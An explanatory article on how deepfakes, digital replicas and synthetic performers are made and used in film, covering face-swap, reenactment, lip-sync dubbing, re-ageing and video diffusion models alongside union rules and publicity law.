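# Deepfakes and synthetic performers in entertainment: how they are made, detected and regulated

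## What deepfakes, digital replicas and synthetic performers are

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with deep learning to pass as real. Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns a task from many examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. The word began as the user name of an anonymous programmer who posted doctored pornography in 2017. Film productions now use similar methods with their actors' consent.

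A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an identifiable real person's face, body or voice, used in a production to create a performance the person did not give. A synthetic performer is a generated character that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real person. "Deepfake" refers to a technique and its effect, while the other two terms refer to who is shown. One clip can therefore be both a deepfake and a digital replica, but a replica made with older computer graphics is not a deepfake. Lawyers and unions also use the term "likeness" for the features that make a person recognisable, such as face, body and voice.

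Usage varies widely. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) uses "digital replica" and "deepfake" interchangeably for any recording "digitally created or manipulated to realistically but falsely depict an individual", whether or not the person agreed and whether or not AI was used. This definition arguably covers a scene that an actor really played if the studio then made the actor look younger. A narrower definition, limited to performances the actor did not give, suits film and television better, because much about consent and pay depends on that distinction.

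### Three cases

Robert Zemeckis's film *Here* (2024) is an example of altered footage. Tom Hanks and Robin Wright play the same characters across several decades. Both acted their scenes on camera, and the effects company Metaphysic then replaced their faces with younger ones. Baillie and Plaete (2025), two of the film's effects supervisors, write in *Time-Traveling VFX* that the production judged traditional 3D and motion-capture methods impractical for so many close-ups. In a trial clip, Metaphysic made Hanks, then 67, look as he did in his twenties. Its software learned the young faces from archive footage, and Jon Peddie Research, which covers the computer-graphics industry, adds that the company built a separate model of each actor for each age. During the shoot, the director's monitor showed the younger faces with a delay of only a few frames, so Hanks and Wright could adjust their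 posture to the age they saw. Zemeckis compared the process to putting on makeup, which is fair to the extent that the timing and expressions were still the actors' own.

Altered footage can change only part of a face. For the American release of the Swedish film *Watch the Skies*, the company Flawless AI changed the actors' lip movements to fit English dialogue, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Hollywood Discovers Saarbrücken-Based Research for the Film Industry*. The technology site Gizmodo reported that the original cast recorded the English lines and consented to the change.

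With a digital replica, the performance is new. In 2026, the producers of *As Deep as the Grave* announced that a generated Val Kilmer would play a role he had accepted before his death but was too ill to perform. His estate gave permission for a fee (AP, 2026). A synthetic performer is not a replica of a real person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, a persona that the company Xicoia launched in 2025.

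The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA uses much the same division. Tim Carter, in slides summarising the union's 2023 settlement with the studios, lists edits to a human performance, generated likenesses of real performers and invented digital performers as separate concepts. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), a bulletin on the contract then in force, told members that a character with a live performer's voice is not a synthetic performer, even if its face is artificial. A character designed to resemble an actual performer counts as a replica. Under the bulletin, if a company types a performer's name and a facial feature into a generator, and the resulting character has that performer's recognisable eyes or nose, the company must obtain the performer's consent and bargain over the use.

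The distinction between replicas and synthetic performers matters because a replica uses the voice and likeness of a performer who must consent and whom the producer must pay, while a synthetic performer involves no such person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, made this point in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, a trade-press report from May 2026. He also said there is "very little distinction between the two" in what they can do on screen. If he is right, a producer who finds an actor's terms too high can get nearly the same result from an invented face, and the rules for replicas will be much less effective unless something also restrains the use of synthetic performers.

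Synthetic performers are not replicas, even though the programs that generate them are trained on the work of many human actors. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* quotes a union statement complaining that the program behind the character was trained on the work of countless professionals without their permission and without paying them. This is a serious complaint about how companies build such programs. But an actor whose films made up a tiny part of the training data will usually find nothing of their own in the finished face, and so has no obvious claim to approve each role or collect a fee for it.

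### Networks, encoders and generators

All of these methods use neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For a picture, the input is the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Layers of simple units multiply and add these values to produce new numbers, which may represent a score or another picture. Training sets the weights. The software runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next example. It may do this millions of times.

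The examples are called training data, and they largely determine what a network can do. Training a network to make Tom Hanks look younger requires pictures of him when he was young. Training a general video generator requires an enormous amount of footage of other people, which is the source of the union's complaint about unpaid performers.

Two kinds of network are common in these systems. An encoder compresses a picture into a much shorter list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from the code. Together they form an autoencoder. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, writes the pair as z = f(x) and x̂ = g(z), where x is the original picture, z the code and x̂ the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. A colour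 picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers. The code is far shorter, so the encoder cannot pass on every pixel. For a face, it has to keep features such as the angle of the head, the shape of the mouth and the direction of the light.

A generator is a network that outputs new pictures or sound. A decoder can serve as a generator if it is given a code that no encoder produced. This tends to fail with a plain autoencoder, because training gives no meaning to the gaps between the codes of real pictures, so a random code often decodes to nonsense. Shirvani describes the usual fix, the variational autoencoder, which is trained to arrange its codes in a smooth, bell-shaped distribution so that almost any code drawn from it decodes to a plausible image.

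The images still come out soft because the network is trained to minimize squared error. When several outputs are about equally likely, their average has the smallest expected error, but averaging several sharp faces produces a blurred one. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) reproduces an experiment in which a network had to predict the next frame in a video of a turning head. The head might have turned slightly more or slightly less, so the network produced a mixture of the possibilities, in which the ears almost vanished and the eyes smeared. Much of the technical progress since then has come from finding ways to avoid this averaging.

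### A short history

Filmmakers were replacing faces digitally more than twenty years before anyone spoke of deepfakes. The magazine The Believer traces the technique to the early 1990s and a shot in *Jurassic Park* (1993), where artists put the face of the young actress Ariana Richards on another body and hardly anyone noticed. The makers of *The Crow* (1994) used it to finish the film after its star, Brandon Lee, died. Mapping Contemporary Cinema, a film-studies site at Queen Mary University of London, lists *Gladiator* (2000) and *Furious 7* (2015) as later cases. In both, a body double performed during the shoot and artists laid the dead actor's face over the double's. Speech was harder because editors had to find usable lines in discarded scenes or splice words together, so many of the earlier films avoided dialogue.

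*Rogue One* (2016) went further and gave Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, new scenes. Guy Henry played the part on set, and the effects house Industrial Light & Magic replaced him with a computer-graphics Cushing. This was fully a digital replica, although it used no deep learning. A visual effects artist writing in The Conversation reported that some viewers found the figure artificial and distracting, while others took it for a living actor. Some people also objected on ethical grounds, although Cushing's estate had given its permission.

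Face-swapping became cheaper in 2017. On 2 November, a forum for face-swapped pornography opened on Reddit, according to Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford. It was named after the user "deepfakes", who put the faces of famous actresses onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*, interviewed him for the magazine Motherboard and compared his results with the studio work in *Rogue One*. His were plainly worse. Sometimes a box appeared around the face, and the mouth and eyes did not quite match the words. But he was apparently a programmer working alone, using free software and pictures from Google searches and YouTube, and a researcher told Cole that an ordinary graphics card could do the processing in hours.

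The programmer explained that, to make his face swaps, he took a few hundred pictures of one face, distorted them in millions of ways, and trained a network to restore the original from each distorted version. When he fed in another person's face, the network treated it as one more distorted picture and "restored" it to the face it had learned. By mid-January 2018, other forum members had packaged the procedure as a program called FakeApp, which VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* describes as user-friendly. Early systems of this kind had to be retrained for every person. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of detection software, describes later models that can swap faces that were not in their training data, and more recent systems that use diffusion, the method behind today's video generators.

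Researchers had meanwhile fixed the blur with generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014. This method trains two networks against each other. A generator produces pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each adjustment to the generator makes its pictures a little harder to distinguish from real ones. Since an average of several faces looks like no photograph, the discriminator soon learns to reject it, and the generator has to produce a single sharp face instead. In the turning-head experiment, adding this training restored the ears. The technology was still limited. Goodfellow's tutorial used real photographs to illustrate what an ideal generator would produce from a large, varied photo collection, because no existing model could do it.

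Diffusion models replaced that contest with gradual noise removal. In training, the software adds random noise to real pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) reached a quality similar to that of a leading adversarial network on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) then used an encoder and decoder to move the process from pixels into the much smaller latent code, where each step takes far less computation.

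Video followed quickly. *Video Diffusion Models* (2022) presented the first results from treating a fixed number of frames as one block of noise, and made longer clips by generating more frames to follow the finished ones. Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) note in *SynthForensics* that the open models of that generation produced clips of at most 25 frames, or about two seconds. Newer generators pair diffusion with the transformer, the network design behind chatbots. Leotta and colleagues name Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 as the leading closed systems at the time of writing.

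These generators also make the three cases less distinct. A face swap needs existing footage, but a current generator can invent a person from a written description, and many of the same models can also animate a single photograph of a real person. Whether the output is a synthetic performer or a digital replica may therefore depend only on what the user supplied.

### The right of publicity

In the United States, the law most directly relevant to copying a performer is the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1953, and a majority of states now recognise the right, but the U.S. Copyright Office found large differences between them. For instance, protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia and 100 in Indiana, while many states offer none. Because the right belongs to an identifiable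 person, it gives no one an obvious claim over a face that doesn't resemble a real person.

An audience, a legislature and a producer with a script all then need to settle how lifelike the video is over a whole performance, whether people or software can still recognise it as generated, and who may make it and on what terms.

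## Replacing or re-animating a real face

In a face swap, a double acts the scene and the film shows the star's face making the double's expressions. In a reenactment, the picture shows the star, but somebody else supplies the expressions. *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects* (Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Disney's research studio and ETH Zurich, describes a swap as changing the identity while leaving the behaviour intact, and a reenactment as keeping the identity while copying in the behaviour. Lip-sync dubbing is a reenactment of little more than the mouth. An age-changing network changes only how old the person looks, keeping the identity and the performance.

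### The shared-encoder swap

The original deepfake program used one encoder and two decoders. To replace a double's face in footage with a star's, it needed many pictures of each person, with varied expressions and angles, but no picture of the double had to match a picture of the star.

Software first finds the face in every picture and marks its landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then rotates, shifts and scales each face until the landmarks sit in standard positions, and stores these changes so it can undo them later. This alignment lets the network use its capacity on the face rather than on the face's position in the frame.

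From the codes that the encoder E produces, decoder D_A rebuilds A's faces and decoder D_B rebuilds B's. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

mean of ‖D_A(E(x_A)) − x_A‖² over pictures of A + mean of ‖D_B(E(x_B)) − x_B‖² over pictures of B

Training adjusts the encoder E using pictures of both people, but it adjusts the decoder D_A using only pictures of A and D_B using only pictures of B. Some programs replace the squared difference with a measure that compares local patterns of light and dark. To make the swap, the software encodes x_A, a frame of A, and decodes the result with D_B. The output, D_B(E(x_A)), should be B's face with A's expression and head angle.

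Training never computes D_B(E(x_A)), so nothing in the formula requires that result, and Naruniec and colleagues say that they impose no check on swapped faces either. The usual explanation, which *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) calls a heuristic, is that D_B is trained only to draw B, so its weights can store B's fixed features, such as the shape of the nose. The short code is then best used for what changes between pictures, such as an open mouth or a turned head. Because the same E encodes both people, it tends to give A's smile and B's smile similar codes, and D_B turns the code for A's smile into a smile on B's face. Training also distorts the faces at random, as the 2017 programmer did. According to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), this helps the network fit one person's identity to differently shaped faces.

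An experiment by Naruniec and colleagues gives this explanation some support. They connected one encoder to eight decoders, using footage of six people, two of whom they had recorded in two kinds of light. The larger network rendered closed eyes and stuck-out tongues better than ordinary two-decoder models did when the footage of B contained no such expressions. An encoder trained on more faces apparently represents expressions more generally.

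The separation is imperfect because a decoder learns how a person looked in the training footage, not just their identity. Two of the eight decoders were trained on the same man, one with indoor footage and the other with outdoor footage. Given the same input, they opened his eyes by different amounts because he had been squinting in the sun.

Lighting causes a similar problem. In *DeepFaceLab* (2020), which describes a widely used open-source program, Petrov, Gao and colleagues found that the plain two-decoder design did not carry over enough of the lighting in the filmed scene. Their alternative uses a single decoder for both people, with two smaller networks between the encoder and the decoder. One of these networks processes both people, and the other processes only the person in the footage.

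### Putting the face back into the frame

The decoder outputs a square picture of an aligned face. The software reverses the alignment and lays the inner part of the new face over A's. If it simply pasted the face in, a seam would show wherever the skin colour or brightness differed.

A common remedy, Poisson blending, keeps the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels of the new face but forces its edge to match the surrounding skin. When the two faces had different lighting, this correction could spread inward, and Naruniec and colleagues found that it sometimes bleached the face. They instead split both pictures into layers, from coarse to fine, then took the two coarsest, which hold the broad light and shade, from A's face and blended only the finer ones. Taking four layers from A produced a mixture of the two people. The two-layer version transfers only soft light, so a hard-edged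 shadow across A's face may be missing from B's.

The same paper shows where this kind of swap fails:

- A hand in front of the face can merge with it and look half transparent.
- Extreme profiles come out blurred if the training footage contained few of them.
- Glasses defeat the blending, because the frames cross the border between the new face and the old head.
- The head keeps A's outline, since the software replaces only the inside of the face.

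A mask can help with hands and hair. Petrov and colleagues' program includes a network that marks such objects so that later steps can leave them out. More footage of B in profile also helps, but it may not exist if B is a dead actor.

In video, the output face also trembles because the software places the landmarks slightly differently in each frame, which shifts the aligned face. Naruniec and colleagues found this especially noticeable at 512 by 512 pixels and above. They removed the visible trembling by detecting the landmarks several times from slightly shifted starting positions and averaging the results.

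The early programs also produced low-resolution faces. In the same comparison, the original deepfake software produced faces of 128 by 128 pixels and *DeepFaceLab* reached 256 by 256 on the available hardware, while Disney's network reached 1,024 by 1,024. Petrov and colleagues added a sharpening network because generated faces tended to lack moles and wrinkles. Such a network adds plausible details that may not match the star's real face.

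### What an adversarial loss adds

Part of this softness is the averaging blur that adversarial training was invented to cure. An adversarial loss brings the same cure to face-swapping. The discriminator, here called C, gives every picture a number between 0 and 1 as its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. The standard form appears in Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey of the field. With averages written as "mean", it is:

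min_G max_C { mean[log C(x)] + mean[log(1 − C(G(z)))] }

Here x is a real face, G is the generator and z is the generator's input. If C gives real faces 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the sum is about −0.21. If C cannot distinguish the two and gives every face 0.5, the sum is about −1.39. Training adjusts C to raise the sum and G to lower it. G can lower it only by making faces that C scores as real.

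A swapping program adds this term, weighted, to the reconstruction error. It still needs the reconstruction error because a sharp face with the wrong expression could satisfy C. In *Production-Ready Face Re-Aging for Visual Effects*, Zoss, Chandran and colleagues (2022) tested the parts separately on an age-changing network. Pixel error alone gave soft pictures, and the adversarial term alone did not age faces adequately within the fixed amount of training. The best results came from combining both with a perceptual loss, which compares pictures by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them.

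### Swapping from a single photograph

Training a shared-encoder network for two people at full resolution took Naruniec and colleagues about three days. One-shot systems avoid this by replacing the personal decoder with an identity vector, a list of numbers that a face-recognition network, already trained to tell people apart, computes from one photograph of B. Two photographs of the same person should give vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely they align, and is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones.

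The swapper takes a frame of A and B's vector, and returns the frame with B's face. SimSwap, an influential system from 2020, uses the vector to rescale the features inside the network. This changes the identity while the spatial arrangement of the features, which carries pose and expression, stays largely the same. Training usually includes an identity loss:

L_id = 1 − cos(f(output), f(photograph of B))

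where f is the recognition network. Li and colleagues point out that this aim conflicts with preserving the performance. A program that returned A's frame unchanged would score perfectly on pose and expression, and would have swapped nothing.

Reconstruction error barely reflects whose face appears in a video. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) put various faces into 64 real videos and compared each result with the original. Cosine similarity to the original person varied by more than 0.75, but the mean error in the compressed face region varied by less than 0.05. Barely visible changes, such as a mild blur, produced errors of around 0.15. When the researchers removed the identity loss from their own system, the similarity of its output to the intended person fell from 0.573 to 0.241.

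Li and colleagues tested 14 face-swapping programs on footage of 1,291 people sitting and talking in front of a phone camera. They measured how often a recognition network matched each swapped face to the right source person among all the candidates. For the InsightFace project's model, the network was right 96.9% of the time on ordinary footage and 95.1% when pose, light or expression varied. Accuracy fell further for most other programs. For FSGAN, from 2019, it fell from 65.1% to 43.7%. Many of the visible failures were around the mouth, which changes shape more than the rest of the face.

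These scores are somewhat suspect because many of the programs were trained using the same kind of recognition network that later scored them. The scores also depend heavily on the footage. Face-Adapter, a diffusion-based program, had the second-highest identity similarity in Li and colleagues' ordinary test, at 0.66, but came last of seven in Luo, Liang and colleagues' test on cinematic clips, at 0.129. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a producer would be unwise to choose a program based on its results with footage of seated people talking to a phone.

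### Keeping the face steady

When a program swaps each frame separately, the face can flicker even if individual frames look good, because small errors differ from frame to frame. *DreamID-V* (2026) gives this as the main difficulty in applying image swappers to video, and *VFace* (2026) adds identity drift and inconsistent expressions. Current systems therefore build on diffusion models that process many frames together. Some erase A's face and fill the hole, guided by landmarks or a 3D model of the face. This gives smoother motion, but landmarks leave out much of what an actor does with their face.

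*Preserving Source Video Realism* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents LivingSwap, a face-swapping method designed for film work that uses the original face as a reference. An image swapper first replaces the face in a few keyframes, which an artist can retouch by hand. A video model then fills in the frames between each pair of keyframes, taking expression and lighting from the original footage. Each finished segment supplies the first frame of the next to avoid visible jumps between them.

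Training such a model requires pairs of videos showing the same performance with two different faces, which nobody can film. The researchers made these pairs by using an older program to put a stranger's face into real clips. They used each fake clip as the input and the real clip as the correct answer, so the network learns to produce footage like the real clips and does not copy the older program's faults.

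Luo, Du and colleagues say that LivingSwap cuts manual editing by a factor of 40. That figure is based on frames rather than working hours. The model produces 81 frames at a time, and an artist has to edit about two of them, but difficult keyframes may take longer than easy ones. The model works at an input resolution of 640, while a face in a 4K close-up can fill most of a frame 2,160 pixels high.

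Face swapping has become much faster. StreamingSwap, a system by Luo, Liang and colleagues, produces about 21 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card and remained stable on videos of up to ten minutes. It reduces computation by generating only the region around the face. In a trial on *DreamID-V*, processing only 39% of the picture cut computation by about three quarters with little loss of quality. StreamingSwap can also work from a short stretch of earlier output, because the filmed performance already supplies the motion.

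On short clips, StreamingSwap produced a weaker likeness than InSwapper, an image-based program common in the industry, with an identity similarity of 0.577 against 0.735. However, StreamingSwap followed the original head pose and lighting more closely. Each run takes about 1.8 seconds, so a live broadcast would need a delay.

### Reenactment

Reenactment animates a person in a picture or video, using a second input called the driver to control how they move. The driver is often a video of somebody else, but *Face Deepfakes* (2025) also lists sound and text. Usually, the network encodes the pictured face and the driver separately and then combines the encodings.

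A 3D face model makes the exchange easy to see. Li and colleagues write the shape of a face as:

S = S̄ + B_id·α + B_exp·β

The shape of a face can be written as S = S̄ + B_id α + B_exp β, where S̄ is the average face, B_id is a set of ways in which faces differ between people, and B_exp is a set of ways in which a face moves. The numbers in α and β set how much of each to add. To reenact a face, software can keep α from the pictured person and take β and the head pose from the driver, the person whose movements are copied. A neural network then turns the resulting shape into a convincing picture. A face swap replaces α instead. DiffSwap, for example, keeps the filmed expression and uses the α of the new face.

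The quality of the result depends on how much of the performance the system's numerical representation captures. FSGAN tracked a sparse set of facial landmarks, which limited fine expressions, and its second version replaced them with a more detailed representation. UniFace++, one of the newer systems in Li and colleagues' survey, represents identity, expression, pose and illumination separately and uses a diffusion model to generate the result. Face-Adapter handles both reenactment and swapping with one model.

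All of these methods are limited by working from a single photograph. If it shows the face from the front with the mouth closed, the network has to generate the teeth and profile without a reference when the driver laughs or turns away. The result may look wrong to anyone who knows the person, even if it looks natural to a stranger. If α and β are not fully separated, some of the driver's face shape can also appear in the picture.

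### Fitting the lips to a new language

Dubbing software alters a finished shot so that the mouth, jaw and lower cheeks move to match new speech. The eyes, head movement and background stay as filmed. The technique was in use well before current generators. Naruniec and colleagues list among reenactment methods a 2015 system called VDub, which altered actors' faces to match a dubbed sound track. The English version of *Watch the Skies* is a recent commercial example.

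To animate a mouth from audio, the network encodes a short stretch of speech around each frame, because the shape of the lips depends on the neighbouring sounds as well as the current one. It combines this with the filmed face and draws a new lower half. The lips must close for "p", "b" and "m", and viewers easily notice when they do not. Speech does not determine the whole expression, since an actor can deliver the same words with a smile or a sneer. The software has to take the rest of the expression from the original shot, where a smile may fall on a different word, or from video of the actor recording the new line.

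The edited area is small but difficult to alter. If a hand or microphone is in front of the lips, the software must redraw the object or work around it, and a profile shows only half the mouth. Teeth and tongue appear briefly in the source footage, so the software may have few good examples to copy. The new lower face must also match the upper face, where the muscles still move as they did when the actor spoke the original line.

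### Changing an actor's age

Age-changing networks take a frame and a target age, and return the same frame with an older or younger face. Zoss and colleagues generated their training images because it is practically impossible to collect photographs of the same people over decades with the same expression, pose and light at every age. They used an existing model to generate 2,000 fictional people, each shown at 14 ages between 18 and 85. Pairing every age with every other, and with itself, gave 196 training pairs per person.

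The re-ageing network FRAN receives the colour picture and two maps that give the present and desired age at each pixel. It returns a correction to each pixel's colour, which the software adds to the original. Because the network does not redraw the whole face, most of the actor's identity and expression survive. Its discriminator also receives the target age, and its training examples of fakes include real pictures labelled with the wrong age. It therefore learns to detect faces that do not look the stated age as well as faces that do not look real.

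The age maps let an artist age only the skin around the eyes, or exaggerate the age change by entering a false present age. For example, a 45-year-old labelled as 80 looks younger at a target age of 20 than he would with the correct label. Zoss and colleagues report less than five seconds of processing per frame, whereas manual work on a single shot can take days.

FRAN processes frames one at a time, but the researchers found its output stable, which they attribute partly to the smoothness of the filmed input. It does not turn hair grey, make large changes to the shape of the head, or cover children, and it made people look slightly too young when the target age was above 50. The average error, measured with an age-estimating network, was 21% on 50 real photographs and 13% on invented faces.

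FRAN learned how faces age in general, so the younger face it produces is plausible but may not match what the audience remembers of a famous actor at 25. Training on archive footage of the actor, as Metaphysic did for *Here*, is closer to a face swap between the same person at two ages. This should give a truer likeness, but it requires enough usable footage from the right years, and there may be very little of an actor who became famous at 50.

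## Generating a whole performance from text, images and sound

A text-to-video generator has no filmed performance to alter, so it has to generate the body, the room, the light and the timing of every gesture. The newest systems generate the voice too. The companies behind the best-known systems publish little about how those systems work. Alibaba is a partial exception, since its Wan Team described an early version of its video model in the technical report *Wan* (2025) and released the weights for anyone to use.

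The model has three parts. An autoencoder compresses video, a text encoder turns the written prompt into numbers, and a transformer removes noise from the compressed video. Most current open generators share this basic design.

### Compressing the clip

An 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels lasts about five seconds at Wan's training rate of 16 frames a second and holds about 224 million colour values. The encoder reduces each frame's width and height by a factor of eight. It keeps the first frame separate and compresses each group of four later frames into one, giving 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent frames. Each latent frame has 160 by 90 positions, with 16 numbers at each position. The latent code therefore has about 4.8 million numbers, roughly a forty-sixth as many as the original clip.

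Because the encoder processes the first frame independently of later ones, it can treat a photograph as a one-frame video. This makes it easier to train on images and video clips together, and to animate a still image.

The decoder has to fill in whatever the encoder discards. An extra's face at the back of a room might be 48 pixels wide, which is only six latent positions, and four frames of movement share one latent frame. The Wan Team trained the autoencoder with reconstruction, perceptual and adversarial losses, much the same mixture used to keep re-aged faces sharp. In the team's sample footage, it blurred lips less than other autoencoders did.

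### From noise to video

Training works on clips that the encoder has already compressed. Let x₁ be one such clip and x₀ a block of random numbers of the same size. The software picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clip. The straight line from one to the other has a constant direction:

v = x₁ − x₀

The network u receives the mixture, the time and the text c, and has to predict that direction. Training minimises:

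mean of ‖u(x_t, c, t) − v‖²

This method, flow matching, is closely related to the original diffusion models, whose networks predicted the added noise. For example, if the clip has the value 0.8 at some position and the noise has −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.25 is −0.1 and the direction from noise to clip is 1.2. Moving in that direction for the remaining 0.75 of the time adds 0.9, which gives the clip's value of 0.8.

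To make a new video, the software starts from fresh noise. The network predicts a direction, the software moves a short way along it, and the process repeats, for example in 50 equal steps. The small steps avoid the averaging blur that squared error would otherwise cause. Near t = 0, the mixture could belong to almost any clip that fits the prompt, so the best prediction points towards an average of them all. After a few steps, the mixture fits fewer clips, and the average narrows until it is close to a single sharp clip.

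The Wan Team first trained its model on still images, because long high-resolution clips made training slow and unstable. It then added five-second clips and raised their resolution in stages. The billions of images and videos came from the company's internal copyrighted sources and from publicly accessible data. Initial filters removed about half of the candidates, including machine-generated pictures, which could noticeably harm the model even if they made up less than 10% of the training data.

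Later filters excluded crowded or heavily obstructed scenes and reduced the share of interview-style footage, which contains little movement. This is sensible for a general video model but an odd choice for training one to generate dramatic performances, because much of film drama consists of people sitting or standing and talking.

### Attention and the text prompt

The transformer works on a sequence of tokens. Wan makes each token from a 2 by 2 block of positions in a latent frame, so a token covers 16 by 16 pixels and, after the first frame, four consecutive video frames.

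In an attention layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. The closer one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value the layer adds to the first. For all tokens together, the calculation is:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns each token's matches into weights that add up to 1. In Wan, every token can use information from every other token in the clip, so a patch of cheek in the last second can take its colour from the same cheek in the first, even if the character has crossed the room in between. Some earlier designs handled space and time in separate layers to save computation, which made this connection less direct.

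A language network converts the prompt into a sequence of 512 vectors. These enter the video model through cross-attention, where the queries come from the video and the keys and values from the text. Other models, such as HunyuanVideo from the Chinese company Tencent, append the text to the video tokens and run ordinary attention over both.

Generators usually strengthen the effect of the prompt with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts one direction with the text and another without it (∅), and the software exaggerates the difference:

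u_guided = u(x_t, ∅, t) + w·[u(x_t, c, t) − u(x_t, ∅, t)]

Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary prediction. A higher value makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but too high a value reduces variety and can make the picture look harsh. Users can replace the empty text with a negative prompt that describes what they want to avoid. Leotta and colleagues used negative prompts such as "blurry, distorted" when they generated videos of people.

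A video generator can only learn to follow the kinds of directions that appear in its training captions. The Wan Team therefore built its own captioning model to describe the training clips in detail. The captioning model was better than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at describing camera angles and camera movement, but worse at describing actions. If that weakness carried over to the video model, users would find it harder to direct the performers' actions than the camera.

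### What 75,600 tokens cost

For the five-second clip, the number of tokens is:

21 × (720/16) × (1280/16) = 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600

Each attention layer compares every token with every other, which makes about 5.7 billion pairs. The network repeats this in every layer and at every step, and guidance doubles the work. According to the Wan Team, the cost of a layer grows as:

αsh² + βs²h

where s is the number of tokens, h is the length of the list that represents each token inside the network, and α and β are constants. The first part grows in proportion to the length of the clip, and the second, which is attention, grows with its square. A 30-second clip of 481 frames has 121 latent frames and 435,600 tokens. It is about six times as long as the first clip, but its attention costs about 33 times as much.

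About 70 seconds of such video would be a million tokens. At that length, attention can account for up to 95% of training time, and the intermediate results of the larger Wan model can take up more than eight terabytes of graphics memory.

Even short clips can be slow to generate. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated five-second clips on a single H200, a data-centre graphics processor. Each clip took about 33 minutes with Wan 2.2, 12 minutes with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 3 minutes with a distilled version of Lightricks's LTX 2.3. Distillation trains a network to produce in a few steps the result that an earlier network produced in many.

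Stronger compression also reduces computation. The Step-Video model compresses time by a factor of 8 and the picture's height and width by 16 each, which leaves an eighth as many latent positions as Wan. It stores four times as many numbers at each position, but the computation needed for attention depends mainly on the number of positions.

Another approach is to generate a long video in pieces, each continuing from the last. Leotta and colleagues list several open models that do this, including MAGI-1 and Helios, which runs in real time. During training, the network normally continues from real frames, but in use it has to continue from frames it generated itself. If a nose is slightly wrong in one piece, the next piece builds on that nose, and the error can grow. Self-Forcing reduces the mismatch between training and use by training the network on continuations of its own output.

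Commercial prices rise less steeply with resolution than the formula would suggest. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists prices for Alibaba's newer Wan 3.0 of 0.3 yuan per second at 480p, 0.6 at 720p and 1.2 at 1080p. The price doubles at each step, roughly in line with the number of pixels, which grows about 2.25 times. The computation for full attention would grow about fivefold. Alibaba may be using forms of attention that need less computation, or charging less than its costs at high resolution.

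### Keeping the same face from shot to shot

A written description does not specify a single face. Thousands of different women fit "a red-haired woman of forty", and the generator produces a different one from each new block of random noise. Keeping the same synthetic performer for more than one shot therefore requires a more specific input.

The simplest method is image-to-video, in which the encoder compresses a still of the character and the network generates the frames that follow. This works well while the character stays in view at a similar angle. When the character turns away and back, the network has to rebuild the face from earlier frames, and it has the same difficulty with unseen profiles and teeth as reenactment from a single photograph.

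A common design encodes reference images as extra tokens, so that attention can copy a scar or a hairline from a reference into any frame without fixing the pose. A sheet showing the character from the front, side and back is therefore more useful than three similar portraits. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the announcement of the company's Seedance 2.5, gives a limit of 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 sound clips per generation. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, takes up to 15 references in all. According to 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, these references can include storyboards and voice samples, and users can also supply up to ten keyframes that fix how chosen moments look.

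Fine-tuning goes further and changes the network itself. The user continues the training on pictures or clips of one person, usually paired with a made-up name that later prompts can use. Retraining all the weights would be expensive, so a popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves each large table of weights W as it is and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million weights. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, the correction has only 160,000. It fits in a small file that anyone with the original model can load. The correction tends to preserve a likeness better than a few references do, but it can also learn whatever else the training pictures have in common, such as a hairstyle or studio lighting. If there are too few pictures or they are too similar, it may be hard to generate the character in any other way.

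The reference or training pictures for a digital replica come from an archive, whereas the producer of a synthetic performer can generate as many as needed. The producer must make sure the generated pictures show the performer consistently before using them.

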